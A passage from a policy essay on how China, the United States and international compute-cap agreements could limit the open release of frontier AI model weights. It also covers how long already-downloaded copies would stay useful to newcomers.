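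China could do the most damage by itself. If it stopped its developers from publishing, newcomers would depend on Meta's Muse Spark Open, Amazon's Ergo, Mistral's Large 4 and their successors. By the estimates given earlier, Mistral is further behind the leaders than the best Chinese open models, so the counterweight would weaken but not disappear. American and European developers would also have a better chance of finding users for their open models.

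The United States cannot stop a Chinese release, but it can make one much less useful. It has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, most users pay for access to large models instead of running them themselves, and the cloud companies that Moonshot approached about K3 are American. A US ban on business use would leave K3 to hosts in other countries, which together have far fewer chips. The US government could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to take the files down, though people would probably share copies privately, as they did with the first LLaMA.

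Washington and Beijing would have to act together to end open release near the frontier. That is unlikely while they compete, because each gains influence when the world builds on its models. An international compute cap would change this, since both governments would have to agree on it and enforce it. In September they already set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI. If a cap agreement did not address open release, newcomers would depend on two governments that had just started cooperating to restrict AI. Anyone who relies on open models as a counterweight to incumbents should therefore want the agreement to include a right to publish them, with the safety conditions stated openly.

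None of these rules would remove copies that people have already downloaded. China's draft does not cover public technology, and neither a European withdrawal order nor an American licence rule can erase a file on a disk in Brazil. People with copies could keep running the model, adapt it and use its outputs to train smaller ones. But businesses under an American ban would have to stop using their copies or break the law, and people without enough chips would still need someone else to host the model.

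How long the copies stayed useful would depend on the cap. At the growth rates used earlier, the leaders' effective compute pulls 14-fold ahead of a published model in one year without a cap. If the model had been trained up to a fixed cap, only better methods could produce that lead, and it would take

log 14 / log 2.8 ≈ 2.6 years

That gives newcomers time to build a business on the old weights, or gives some of them time to raise the money and get the chips for their own training run. They would then need permission to train the model and, if they wanted to help anyone else, permission to publish its weights.
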